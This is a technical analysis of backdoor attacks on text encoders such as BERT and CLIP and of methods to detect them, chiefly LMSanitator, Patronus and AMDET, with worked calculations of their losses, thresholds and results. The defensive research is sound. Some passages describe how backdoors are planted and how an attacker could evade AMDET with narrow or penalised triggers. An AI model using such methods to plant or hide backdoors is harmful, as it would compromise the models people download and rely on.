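Most words have one to three tokens, so Wei and colleagues chose seven embeddings, which should be enough for triggers of up to three words. Three words of three tokens each would need nine positions, but the shortfall may not matter much, since part of a long trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

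Every loop starts from real embeddings, in the region that the encoder's training covered. But the formula for the starting rows can't be complete. The experiments ran up to 1,000 loops, and in a table with 30,522 rows, numbered from 0, loop 436 would already need rows 30,520 to 30,526, the last five of which don't exist. Wrapping around to the top of the table would be a poor solution, because loop 437 would start from rows 68 to 74, almost the same as rows 70 to 76 in loop 1. A reimplementation would do better to draw the starting rows at random.

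LMSanitator changes the learning rate because the loss is flat in most places and steep near a solution. Small steps make no progress on the flat parts, and large steps overshoot on the steep ones. In the search experiments, the rate started at 0.005 for BERT and ERNIE and 0.02 for the other encoders. When the gradient exceeds 0.005, which suggests that the search has reached a steep part, LMSanitator lowers the rate to a hundredth of its starting value for the rest of the loop.

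LMSanitator stops a search loop after two epochs if the displacement is still too small, because Wei and colleagues found that such loops rarely converge later. The required displacement in the search experiments was 0.2 for BERT and ERNIE and 0.1 for the other models. These thresholds are low, since a target vector of $+1$s and $-1$s orthogonal to the clean outputs has a displacement of more than 1.

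### The diversity loss in numbers

The diversity loss is LMSanitator's concentration term. For a given output coordinate, LMSanitator converts the values from the 32 sentences in a batch into positive shares $p_1,\dots,p_{32}$ that add up to 1, and computes their Shannon entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$. The entropy is highest when every sentence gives the same value, because the shares are then equal. The loss is minus the entropy, so lowering the loss brings the outputs together.

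High entropy here means that the sentences agree, although it usually indicates variety. Each share belongs to one sentence, so equal shares mean that no sentence stands out. The entropy has to be calculated across sentences, because entropy over the 768 coordinates of a single output would measure whether that output is flat, not whether different sentences agree.

Wei and colleagues don't explain how they convert the values into shares. Dividing each value by the total doesn't work, since output values can be negative. The obvious choice is a softmax across the batch, and the following calculations assume it. For one coordinate and a batch of four sentences, the results are:

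| Values for the four sentences | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1.386 |
| 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.299, 0.299, 0.201, 0.201 | 1.367 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.440, 0.440, 0.060, 0.060 | 1.058 |

In the last row, the exponentials of 1 and $-1$ are 2.718 and 0.368, and the four exponentials add up to 6.172. The shares are therefore $2.718/6.172=0.440$ and $0.368/6.172=0.060$. The maximum for four sentences is $\ln 4=1.386$, which is reached whenever all four have the same value. Since any shared value works, the loss doesn't favour a particular target vector.

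For a batch of 32, the maximum is $\ln 32=3.466$. LMSanitator's default threshold is 3.446, which leaves very little room for disagreement. If each coordinate is 0.2 for half of the sentences and $-0.2$ for the other half, the entropy is 3.4461 and the candidate barely passes. With values of $1$ and $-1$ it is 3.138, and the candidate fails clearly. For small differences between sentences, the entropy for a batch of $N$ is approximately

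$$H\approx\ln N-\frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a coordinate across the batch. The threshold therefore allows a standard deviation of about 0.2, compared with target values of $+1$ and $-1$.

The threshold also limits how many sentences can fail to respond to the insertion. Suppose the target vector has equal numbers of $+1$s and $-1$s, and the output for a sentence that doesn't respond is zero in every coordinate. The candidate passes with one such sentence in the batch, when the average entropy is 3.447, but fails with two, when it is 3.432.

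The threshold has to change with the batch size $N$, but Wei and colleagues say only that larger batches need a lower value for the loss. The approximation gives a minimum entropy of $\ln N-0.02$, which is 4.139 for a batch of 64. But if an encoder's clean outputs already vary by less than 0.2 per coordinate, nearly any insertion passes this test, and only the displacement can reveal a backdoor.

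The printed algorithm misleadingly compares the displacement bound with the total loss. According to the accompanying text, the bound applies only to the distance loss. The diversity loss alone is $-3.138$ even when half the values are $1$ and half are $-1$, far below the bound of $-0.1$, so nearly every loop would count as a success under the printed version.

### How the two losses trade off

The approximation also shows how LMSanitator weights concentration relative to displacement. The spread $S$, the mean squared distance between the outputs for two sentences, is about $2\sigma^2$, so the diversity loss is about $S/4-\ln N$. With equal weights, the search minimises roughly $S/4-D$. This is equivalent to minimising $S-4D$, so displacement has four times the weight of the spread.

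This is more than the two-coordinate example allows. There, candidate A gave both sentences the same output, while candidate B merely swapped their outputs, and the search chose B for any displacement weight above 2. LMSanitator's search would also choose B with the exact entropy, because the combined distance and diversity loss is $-2-0.693=-2.69$ for A and $-4-0.365=-4.37$ for B.

Wei and colleagues rely on the entropy threshold to remove such candidates afterwards. They also observe that the distance loss falls first and the diversity loss falls mainly in the last two epochs.

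LMSanitator varied the two weights while keeping their sum at 2, and equal weights missed the fewest POR backdoors on every architecture tested. These results don't support putting more weight on diversity as a remedy. Displacement may be easier for the optimiser to follow while the outputs are still far from agreeing.

### Does the path loss repel the right vector?

A successful loop may only rediscover a vector that an earlier loop already found. The path loss is supposed to prevent this. If $c_1,c_2,\dots$ are the vectors found so far, Wei and colleagues define it as

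$$\mathcal L_P=-\max_i\, d\big(f(x\oplus P),\,c_i\big),$$

where $d$ is the mean squared distance. The loss is zero while the list is empty. With one vector on the list, it works as intended, since moving away from that vector lowers the loss.

With two or more vectors, the maximum selects the one farthest from the current output. This pushes the search even farther from that vector, but not away from the one it is about to rediscover. For example, suppose the output is divided into four blocks and the search has already found $a=(+,+,-,-)$ and its opposite $-a$, but not $b=(+,-,+,-)$.

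| Output of the next loop | Distance to $a$ | Distance to $-a$ | Path loss with maximum | Path loss with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ again | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| $b$, a new vector | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

A lower loss is better, so the printed formula favours going back to $a$. At the default weight of 0.5, this advantage lowers the total loss by 1, as much as a sizeable displacement does. If the two known vectors are orthogonal instead of opposite, the formula gives $-2$ both for a known vector and for a new one orthogonal to both, so it doesn't discourage repeats. Taking the minimum distance fixes both cases, because the search then moves away from the nearest known vector.

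The conference paper by Wei and colleagues has the same formula as their longer technical report, and both also describe in words how to find the maximum distance, so this is not a misprint in one version. However, they describe the loss as meant to rise when the output approaches a known vector, and with several known vectors, only using the minimum distance reliably has this effect.

Some of the results would fit a search that used the maximum. On each XLNet model in the comparison with PICCOLO, for example, 20 convergences yielded only two target vectors. A search that had found two opposite vectors could alternate between them, since each is as far as possible from the other. The same result would occur if two of the vectors were much easier to reach than the rest. Wei and colleagues don't report which two vectors the loops found, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

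The maximum causes another problem because the algorithm adds candidates to the list before filtering them. A false candidate with an extreme output may be the farthest vector in every later loop, and the path loss would then exclude all the real ones. With the minimum, a false candidate affects only searches that come close to it, so the minimum is the better choice for a new implementation. The original code is public and was last updated in August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Users of that code should check whether it computes the maximum or the minimum.

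### Searches on 42 backdoored encoders

Wei and colleagues tested how many target vectors a long search can recover. They planted six in each of 42 models built from 12 encoders. Twelve models had POR backdoors, and another 12 had a variant of POR that controls the outputs of all ordinary tokens. Only ten had BToP backdoors, because that attack doesn't work on XLNet, and only eight had NeuBA backdoors, because NeuBA failed to train on several encoders.

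After 1,000 loops per model, LMSanitator found 239 of the 252 vectors, or 94.8%. In the comparison with PICCOLO, it found only 33 of 72 after 20 loops per model. The 1,000-loop search covered more attacks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the high recall clearly comes from repeating the search.

The 13 missing vectors suggest that some vectors are much harder to reach than others. In the comparison with PICCOLO, the lowest convergence rate for any encoder was one loop in 20. At that rate, 1,000 loops would produce 50 convergences. If all six vectors were equally easy to reach, the probability of missing a particular one in 50 convergences would be only $(5/6)^{50}$, or about 0.01%, but the actual miss rate was 5%. Unequal difficulty would also explain why so many successful loops repeat earlier finds.

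In practice, a defender doesn't know how many vectors the attacker planted, so they can't tell when they have found them all. Wei and colleagues suggest stopping after 200 consecutive loops without a new vector. With this rule, LMSanitator still found 228 of the 252 vectors (90.5%), which is the more realistic figure.

The settings in these experiments favoured finding more vectors over avoiding false alarms. For the smaller RoBERTa, the required displacement was 0.1, compared with 0.5 when testing whether a model had a backdoor at all. These looser settings suit a defender who already knows the encoder is backdoored and wants the remaining vectors. But a long search with them is not suitable for judging an unknown encoder, where a false find would matter more.

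LMSanitator also searched two models that NeuBA's developers had published on Hugging Face, a BERT and a RoBERTa with six backdoors each. This was a useful independent check because Wei and colleagues had not chosen the triggers or target vectors. The RoBERTa's triggers included word fragments such as "practition" and strings of punctuation, and the BERT's were mathematical symbols such as ≈ and ∈. LMSanitator found all six target vectors in the RoBERTa and five of the six in the BERT.

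LMSanitator could recover five vectors from NeuBA's published BERT, although only one of the model's six triggers worked reliably when Ji and colleagues tested them in finished classifiers. A backdoor can therefore be easy to find in the published encoder even if its trigger has little effect after fine-tuning.

### Vectors that nobody planted

The searches also returned vectors that the attacker had not chosen. Wei and colleagues traced these to two triggers appearing in one sentence, which combines their target vectors. For example, inserting both "qt" and "pt" produced an output very similar to one of the unexpected vectors. Seven free embeddings are enough to imitate two short triggers at once, so a search can return a combination of target vectors instead of a single one.

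Distances between vectors can help a defender recognise such combinations. If a combination is the exact average of two orthogonal vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s, it is zero in the half of the coordinates where they differ, so its mean squared distance from each is only 0.5. The average of two opposite vectors is zero everywhere, and its mean squared distance from each is 1.

To identify vectors that combine the effects of two triggers, a defender can compare each recovered vector with the midpoint of every pair of others. This is only a guide, because an encoder may not average the two effects exactly. Six planted vectors form 15 pairs, so combinations could outnumber the planted vectors in a long search. The number of distinct vectors found is therefore a poor estimate of the number of triggers, although a combination is as good a sign of a backdoor as a planted vector.

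Zhao and colleagues observed something similar when they searched for trigger words instead of vectors. They found words that activated a backdoor even though the attacker hadn't chosen them. They suspect that training several triggers together creates these extra triggers.

### Removing the path loss and the learning-rate drop

Wei and colleagues removed the path loss and the learning-rate drop one at a time to see what each contributes. They used POR to backdoor 30 copies of the smaller BERT and 30 of the smaller RoBERTa, then counted how many loops and convergences it took to find three different vectors. The minimum is three convergences, and any more are repeats.

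Without the path loss, the search converged more often on vectors it had already found. The effect was largest on BERT, where the search found only two different vectors in 1,000 loops. The full method needed 53 loops to find three.

The path loss helps, but this experiment can't show whether it used the maximum or the minimum. The two are identical until the search finds a second vector. After that, the maximum can still lead to a new vector if the attacker planted the opposite of one already found, and such opposites are common in a set of six block vectors. The difference should be clearer in searches for the fourth, fifth and sixth vectors, which this test didn't measure.

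In the same kind of test, a larger weight on the path loss reduced the number of repeats, but too large a weight kept the search from converging. Wei and colleagues recommend a value between 0.25 and 0.5.

Without the learning-rate drop, the search on RoBERTa hardly ever converged, so it needed many more loops, but it didn't repeat itself more often. The search on BERT was unaffected, possibly because it starts at a quarter of RoBERTa's learning rate and is therefore less likely to overshoot.

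### The same search with real tokens

Zhao and colleagues object that fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so the trigger may no longer produce the vector that the defender found. Measurements by Wei and colleagues support this. They trained a backdoored RoBERTa on 6,000 news articles, once by fine-tuning and once by prompt-tuning, which freezes the encoder and changes only a small set of added parameters. Triggered text still gave outputs close to the target vector after prompt-tuning, but far from it after fine-tuning.

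This is a problem for a defender who wants to use the vector to recognise triggered text in a fine-tuned model, but not for one who scans the encoder as downloaded.

A trigger word stays the same no matter how the weights change, so Zhao and colleagues search for words with their method, Patronus. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token swap would lower its contrastive loss, and it follows several promising combinations at once. For triggers with more than one token, it uses PICCOLO's method of turning words into embeddings. For comparison, they rebuilt LMSanitator's search to choose real tokens instead of free embeddings.

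They tested both searches on 15 encoders with NeuBA and two versions of POR, 180 models and 1,080 triggers in total. Half the models had short triggers such as "vo", and the other half had whole words such as "Riemann". The ranges in the table cover the three attacks.

| Search | Rounds | Short triggers found | Word triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator, rebuilt for tokens | 100 | 90–93% | 61–76% |
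| Patronus | 5 | 99–100% | 77–86% |

These figures show how well LMSanitator's approach works when used to identify the trigger. They don't replicate LMSanitator's 94.8%, because they are based on trigger words instead of target vectors and come from a different search.

These results also help explain why PICCOLO failed on POR encoders. Both searches in the table were restricted to real tokens, and both recovered most of the triggers without a proxy classifier. PICCOLO is therefore unlikely to have failed only because it was restricted to real words, and the label loss becomes a more plausible cause. The results don't show whether DBS's token weights would work equally well, because these searches swap one real token for another rather than blending tokens.

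Whole words remained harder to find than short strings. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer splitting some words into several pieces. The backdoor then depends on a combination of tokens, and the gradient for any one of them is less useful for guiding the search.

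## Recovering backdoors in CLIP-type text encoders with AMDET

LMSanitator and Patronus scan encoders such as BERT, whose outputs usually go to a text classifier. AMDET (Wang, Zhang et al., *Assimilation Matters*, November 2025) scans the text encoders of CLIP and similar models, which match texts with images. It also optimises a free embedding, but it uses only one, always puts it in the same position, and judges it mainly by how similar the tokens within a single text become.

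### What an attack on CLIP's text encoder does

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The text encoder is also a standard part of other systems, such as Stable Diffusion, which uses it to turn a prompt into the vectors that guide the generated picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, point out that such systems usually use the encoder unchanged. The attacker therefore doesn't have to worry about fine-tuning, which can weaken a backdoor in BERT.

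Their attack starts from a clean encoder $f_0$ and trains a copy $f$ of it to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\cos\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\cos\big(f(x\oplus t),f_0(y)\big).$$

The first term keeps the encoding of clean prompts unchanged, the second makes the encoder treat every prompt containing the trigger $t$ like one fixed text $y$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Planting one backdoor takes less than two minutes. In one example, the trigger was a Cyrillic "o", which looks the same as the Latin letter, and a prompt for boats on a lake that contained it produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

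The target vector in this attack is the clean encoder's output for a real text, so it doesn't look unusual the way POR's block vectors do.

Poisoning captions in the training data seems to be less effective. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) tested such an attack on CLIP in *Beyond Native Success*. Even with the strongest version they could find, adding the trigger to a text search made the attacker's target slightly less likely to rank first. The more serious threat is an encoder that someone has altered directly and uploaded.

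AMDET's tests cover the attack by Struppek and colleagues and a variant in which the target vector is the image encoder's output for a chosen picture. Wang and colleagues credit the variant to Carlini and Terzis. But as Struppek and colleagues note, Carlini and Terzis put their backdoors in the image encoder, so the version with a text trigger is probably an adaptation.

### One embedding after the start token

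CLIP's tokenizer puts a start token before the text and an end token after it, then pads the sequence to 77 tokens. The encoder is causal, so each token receives information only from the tokens before it (*STEDiff*, 2026). AMDET inserts its free embedding $v$ directly after the start token, where every later token can attend to it.

The encoder's attention weights determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. In clean CLIP models, the start token gets most of the weight. *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) found that it receives 0.68 of the end token's attention in the last layer. Wang and colleagues found that in a backdoored encoder, attention concentrates on the trigger instead. The outputs of all tokens in the text also become similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. They call this similarity feature assimilation and found it in three types of encoder, using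 375 clean and 375 triggered texts. During the attacker's training, the shift in attention and the rise in similarity happened at almost the same time.

Concentrated attention can't be the whole cause, since clean text has it too. The size of what the favoured token passes on also matters. Suppose each token's new vector is 68% of a shared contribution and 32% of its own contribution, which has length 1 and is orthogonal to all the others. If the shared contribution also has length 1, two such vectors have a cosine similarity of

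$$\frac{0.68^2}{0.68^2+0.32^2}=0.82.$$

If the shared contribution has length 0.2, the similarity is only 0.15, although the attention weights are the same. Wang and colleagues prove that triggered text has more similar tokens, but their proof assumes this kind of difference between the trigger and the start token. They published measurements of the attention weights and the final similarities but not of this difference, so it remains an assumption.

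### The three losses

Write $f_i(x)$ for the output at token $i$, $f(x)$ for the output that represents the whole text, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, such as the official CLIP. AMDET's losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{assim}}=-\sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_i(x\oplus v),\,f_j(x\oplus v)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dev}}=\sum_x\cos\big(f(x\oplus v),\,f(x)\big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_x\cos\big(f(x\oplus v),\,f_{\text{ref}}(x\oplus v)\big),$$

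where $N$ is the number of tokens. The search minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{assim}}+\lambda\mathcal L_{\text{dev}}+\gamma\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}$. The deviation and anchor losses are cosine versions of the displacement term and the reference-model term, and the assimilation loss rewards similar tokens.

None of these terms compares different texts. Suppose an insertion gives every token of one text the output $(1,0)$ and every token of another text the output $(0,1)$. The tokens within each text agree perfectly, but the two texts remain as distinguishable as before, so the insertion is not a backdoor that fixes the output. AMDET's assimilation loss nevertheless gives it the best possible score, whereas LMSanitator's diversity loss would penalise it.

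POR changes only the [CLS] output, so the token representations of a triggered text need not become alike. AMDET's main signal would therefore probably be missing from a BERT with this backdoor. A defender using AMDET on BERT should replace or supplement the assimilation loss with a comparison across texts.

The paper's method description sets the loss weights to $\lambda=\gamma=0.1$, but its experimental settings list 1 for both. As printed, $\mathcal L_{\text{assim}}$ sums 5,929 cosines for each 77-token text, while each of the other two losses has only one. At a weight of 1, turning the output from the clean direction to its exact opposite would then lower the total loss by 2, the same as raising the average token similarity by about 0.0003. The other two losses would hardly matter, but the ablations show that they do, so the code presumably averages the token similarities.

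With averaging, the choice of weight matters. Raising token similarity from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.4, and making the output orthogonal to the clean one lowers it by 1 or 0.1, depending on the weight. Anyone who reimplements AMDET should check the published code for the averaging and the weights.

### Embeddings that take over a clean encoder

Wang and colleagues also ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP, which they assume has no planted backdoor. The search still found an embedding that made the tokens alike and moved the output away from its clean value. Loading this embedding into an image generator produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call such an embedding a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that mislead a model on almost any input.

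Ordinary training often leaves weaknesses of this kind. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models that nobody had deliberately poisoned, with at least one in each model. In one sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the label of 90% of the test sentences. They argue that an attacker can exploit such a trigger as well as a planted one.

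The embedding from CLIP is less dangerous than "tomatoes" because it need not match any token that a user could type. But it is a serious problem for a scanner. Because it overrides the text, testing the outputs alone can't show that it is harmless, and the defender needs other evidence of whether an attacker put it there.

### The curvature filter

Wang and colleagues use the shape of the loss around the solution. They plotted the loss near the recovered embeddings and saw a smooth, symmetric bowl in backdoored encoders and an irregular surface in clean ones. To turn this into a number, AMDET chooses two orthogonal directions $\delta$ and $\eta$ of length 1, with $\delta$ pointing down the gradient, and computes

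$$H(a,b)=\mathcal L(v+a\,\delta+b\,\eta)$$

for many values of $a$ and $b$. At each interior point it estimates the second derivatives from neighbouring values, for example

$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial a^2}\approx\frac{H(a+h,b)-2H(a,b)+H(a-h,b)}{h^2},$$

and collects them in a $2\times2$ matrix. The two eigenvalues of this matrix give the curvature along its main directions. A positive eigenvalue means that the surface curves upwards, as in a bowl. AMDET's statistic is the share of positive eigenvalues over all points.

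| Loss near the solution | Eigenvalues | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl, $a^2+b^2$ | 2 and 2 | 100% |
| Tilted bowl, $a^2+b^2+5a$ | 2 and 2 | 100% |
| Saddle, $a^2-b^2$ | 2 and −2 | 50% |

The paper's explanation for the difference is less convincing than its plots. The paper argues that the embedding $v$ recovered from a backdoored encoder is a local minimum because the attacker's training explicitly optimised the backdoor feature, while $v$ from a clean encoder comes from the search alone and may lie on a slope. But AMDET finds $v$ by the same search in both cases. The attacker changed the encoder's weights and never optimised $v$ or AMDET's loss. If $v$ from a clean encoder lies on a slope, the search has not finished.

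A slope also has no effect on the statistic, because the second derivatives of a linear term are zero. The tilted bowl in the table scores the same as the level one. The filter can therefore detect irregular curvature, but not the asymmetry that the explanation relies on. It may still work, but the support for it is empirical.

Anyone implementing the method must also make some choices themselves. It draws $a$ and $b$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, but the formula for the second derivatives needs evenly spaced points. The gradient is zero at a true minimum, so the direction of $\delta$ depends on rounding errors and on which texts are in the batch.

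### The decision rule

AMDET reports a backdoor if the embedding meets three conditions on a set of test prompts:

1. The average token similarity is above 0.8 for at least 99% of the prompts.
2. The cosine similarity between the output with $v$ and the clean output is below 0 for at least 95% of them.
3. At least 80% of the curvature eigenvalues are positive.

In the published algorithm, AMDET checks these conditions after each update and stops at the first success. If no check succeeds in two passes over its 4,000 prompts, it classifies the encoder as clean. With batches of ten, this allows up to 800 updates, so a clean encoder has many chances to meet the conditions by accident.

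The paper leaves unclear whether padding counts in the token condition, and the result depends on it. In a causal encoder, later tokens can't change the start token's output. For example, a text of four one-token words has seven tokens once $v$ and the start and end tokens are included. If the backdoor makes the other six outputs identical, and they are orthogonal to the start token's output, the average similarity over all pairs is $(6^2+1)/7^2=0.76$, so even a perfect backdoor fails the condition. If padding counts, the same text can reach $(76^2+1)/77^2=0.97$. But then a short clean text is mostly padding, and it may pass without any insertion if the padding outputs are alike. Long prompts reduce both problems.

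The deviation condition is strict for this kind of attack. The attacker's target is the output for an ordinary text or picture, and ordinary texts may well have positive similarities to each other. If most of them do in a given encoder, the attacker's own trigger would fail the condition, and the search could meet it only by finding an embedding that deviates more than the real target.

### Results on 3,600 encoders

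Wang and colleagues tested three encoder families, CLIP, LongCLIP (a version of CLIP for longer texts) and SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss). For each family and each of the two attacks, they trained 20 backdoored encoders for every trigger length from 1 to 15 tokens, or 1,800 in total. They also fine-tuned 1,800 clean encoders on ordinary picture captions.

In the table, recall is the share of backdoored encoders that AMDET found, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The false-alarm rates follow from these two figures if each row includes 300 clean and 300 backdoored encoders. The last column compares the encoder's output for the recovered embedding with its output for the real trigger.

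| Encoder | Target | Precision | Recall | Clean encoders flagged | Similarity to real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 87.3% | 91.7% | 13% | 0.86 |
| CLIP | Picture | 87.7% | 90.7% | 13% | 0.88 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 88.3% | 98.0% | 13% | 0.83 |
| LongCLIP | Picture | 87.9% | 94.7% | 13% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | Text | 100% | 79.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP | Picture | 100% | 78.7% | 0% | 0.49 |

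Averaged over the six rows, precision is 91.9%, recall is 88.9%, and F1, which combines the two, is 89.9%. On CLIP and LongCLIP, AMDET found most backdoors but also flagged about one clean encoder in eight. On SigLIP, it flagged no clean encoders but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

The similarity of about 0.5 on SigLIP is an angle of about 60 degrees, so AMDET often detected a backdoor without recovering its target accurately. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training loss spreads its outputs more widely, which makes inversion harder. The thresholds may also be too strict for SigLIP, which would explain the missed backdoors and the lack of false alarms.

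On CLIP, trigger length made little difference to recall, which stayed above 90% for every length from 1 to 15 tokens, even though AMDET optimises only one embedding. AMDET doesn't have to identify the trigger's tokens, so it can use one unrestricted vector to imitate the effect of a whole sentence. Recall was lower, at about 80%, when Wang and colleagues planted up to five triggers in one encoder, but they still describe the method as insensitive to the number of triggers.

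They also tested an attacker who knows about AMDET and adds a penalty on token similarity to the training loss. At the strongest setting, the trigger still worked 97.5% of the time, and AMDET found 97.1% of the backdoored encoders. The paper doesn't report how far the penalty lowered token similarity. Since the attack lost little effectiveness, the penalty may have been too weak to test the defence properly. DECREE failed only after its developers doubled a comparable penalty.

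An attacker could avoid AMDET by making the trigger less general. Wang and colleagues assume that one fixed trigger sends every text to the target. Xiang and colleagues built a backdoor, BadTextTower, whose trigger "xbtd" makes CLIP treat a text about automobiles as one about airplanes. Its training limits the trigger's effect on unrelated texts. On pictures of airplanes, the triggered text succeeded 99.1% of the time. In searches of everyday photographs, the trigger raised the share that ranked the attacker's target first by 52.5 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues didn't run AMDET on BadTextTower, but the real trigger would fail AMDET's rule, which requires nearly all of a varied set of prompts to change. A defender could scan with prompts about one subject at a time, but would need a separate search for every subject an attacker might choose.

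### What each loss contributes

In the ablations on CLIP described earlier, recall fell to zero without the reference model, and precision fell from 75.7% to 55.8% without the deviation loss. The effects are easier to see in the false-alarm rates, which can again be calculated from precision and recall if half of the encoders were clean.

| Losses used | Clean encoders flagged | Similarity to real output |
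|---|---|---|
| All three | 31% | 0.89 |
| Without deviation | 79% | 0.89 |
| Without assimilation | 26% | 0.17 |
| Without the reference model | – | 0 |

The deviation loss is essential for deciding whether an encoder is backdoored, because without it the scanner flags four out of five clean encoders, which makes it nearly useless. It matters less for finding the backdoor, since recall and the accuracy of the recovered target were just as good without it. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as mainly an aid to stable optimisation that brings small improvements, which fits the recall and target results but not the false alarms.

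The size of this effect is puzzling. If the decision rule stayed the same, the output still had to turn away from its clean value, and a search that no longer optimizes for this should meet the condition less often. Wang and colleagues may have removed the matching condition along with the loss, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

The paper lists a precision of 50% in the row without the reference model, which is an error. The scanner did not detect any backdoored encoders in that row, so its precision is either zero or undefined. The 50% could be its accuracy, if it labeled every encoder clean and half of them were clean.

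Natural backdoor features probably explain the zero recall. A fine-tuned CLIP probably inherits the natural feature of the official model. Without the anchor loss, the search may converge on this feature in every encoder, backdoored or not, and the curvature filter then rejects the result. The anchor loss penalizes the feature because the official model responds to it in the same way. AMDET runs only one search per encoder. Repeated searches from different starting points, as in LMSanitator, might find the backdoor without a reference model, but nobody appears to have tried this.

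Even with all three losses, precision on CLIP is 75.7% in the ablations, compared with about 87% in the main results, and the false-alarm rate is 31% instead of 13%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. The threshold for positive eigenvalues doesn't account for it, since raising the threshold from 80% to 90% lowered recall to 90.1%, close to the main results, but raised precision only to 78.4%. The two sets of experiments may have used different loss weights, which would also explain why the paper states two values. Until someone repeats the tests, the lower precision is safer to plan with.

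### Depending on a trusted reference model

AMDET needs a reference model, which limits the encoders it can scan. It suits a common case where someone downloads a fine-tuned CLIP from a stranger and can compare it with the official release. It can't vet the official release itself, because the suspect and the reference would be the same model. The anchor loss would then be 1 for every text, leaving only the two losses that found no backdoors in the ablation. An encoder that a company trained from scratch poses the same problem, because it has no clean related model to serve as the reference.

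A reference from a reputable publisher can also have a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes one that was apparently unintended. A public training set contained 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. Models trained on such data learned the picture as a trigger, and a pattern recovered from a published OpenCLIP model worked on 98.9% of test images. This backdoor is in the image encoder, so it would not mislead AMDET directly. But repeated captions could have a similar effect on a text encoder, and AMDET would have difficulty finding a backdoor that the suspect encoder inherited from its reference.

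A defender who has a clean relative of the suspect encoder can also look for changed outputs on prompts without a trigger. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* compared clean and poisoned encoders after an attack like that of Struppek and colleagues. When the target was a black-and-white photographic style, prompts that asked for this style in ordinary words drifted 9.4 times as far from the clean output as control prompts did. When the target was a dog, the ratio was 1.5. This check needs no inversion, but the defender doesn't know the target and would have to try prompts on many subjects and styles to notice the drift.

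## Deciding whether a recovered vector is a backdoor

A converged search is weak evidence of a backdoor on its own, because an optimiser can also find high-scoring insertions in clean encoders. A defender needs rules for rejecting these false positives and an estimate of how often the rules fail.

### LMSanitator's two filters

LMSanitator runs 30 search loops and puts each candidate through two filters. If at least one candidate survives both, it reports a backdoor.

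Wei and colleagues' first filter discards any candidate whose free embeddings have a coordinate outside the range of values in the embedding table. This removes insertions that work only because of their size. A vector far longer than any real embedding can outweigh the rest of the sentence even in a clean encoder, and no text could produce such a vector.

The check is lenient because it tests each coordinate separately. Suppose the values in the table run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the longest real embedding has a length of 2. A free embedding with every coordinate at 0.5 has a length of $0.5\sqrt{768}\approx13.9$ and still passes, though a limit on length would reject it.

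The second filter, the entropy threshold, removes insertions that move the outputs without bringing them together. In the detection test, the threshold was 3.446 for three of the four encoders and 3.449 for the smaller RoBERTa. These values lower the permitted standard deviation per coordinate from about 0.20 to 0.18.

Neither filter removes an embedding of normal size that sends every sentence to the same distant output in a clean encoder. *Assimilation Matters* uses its curvature filter against such natural backdoor features, but LMSanitator has no equivalent filter.

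### Thresholds from five known backdoors

For each architecture, Wei and colleagues backdoored five practice models, called shadow models, with BToP and used them to set the thresholds and the learning rate.

This assumes that an unknown attack will resemble BToP and that the attacker trained until the outputs settled near the target vectors. The paper mentions no clean shadow models, so the thresholds may reflect how real triggers behave more than what a clean encoder can produce by accident.

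### The test on 960 models

The test covered BToP, NeuBA, POR and POR-NER, the variant of POR that controls the outputs of all ordinary tokens. For each attack and architecture, Wei and colleagues scanned 30 backdoored and 30 clean models. Each backdoored model had six triggers, drawn from 200 random words and two-word phrases. The attack columns show how many of the 30 backdoored models LMSanitator missed.

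| Encoder | POR | NeuBA | BToP | POR-NER | All misses | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 2 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 27 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 120 | 13 of 120 | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 | 93.3% |
| BERT-base | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 97.9% |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 40 of 480 | 29 of 480 | 92.8% |

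The paper reports 93.3% accuracy for POR-NER on RoBERTa-base, but its counts of one false alarm and no misses in 60 tests give $59/60=98.3\%$. The 93.3% is probably a misprint, because the reported average for that encoder, 94.6%, agrees with the counts.

LMSanitator missed only one backdoor of the kind used to tune its settings. The same settings worked well on POR but less well on NeuBA and POR-NER. The thresholds may not be the cause, since 24 of the 37 misses on those two attacks came from RoBERTa-large, where the search often fails to converge.

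The false alarms were also uneven, with 24 in 240 tests at [CLS], four in 120 at [MASK] and one in 120 at the ordinary tokens. This may be because Wei and colleagues made the clean models by fine-tuning the original encoders on six classification tasks, and such training tends to pull the [CLS] outputs of each class together. An insertion that resembles a typical word of one class could then send most sentences to the same region even without a backdoor. If so, encoders scanned as published should produce fewer false alarms.

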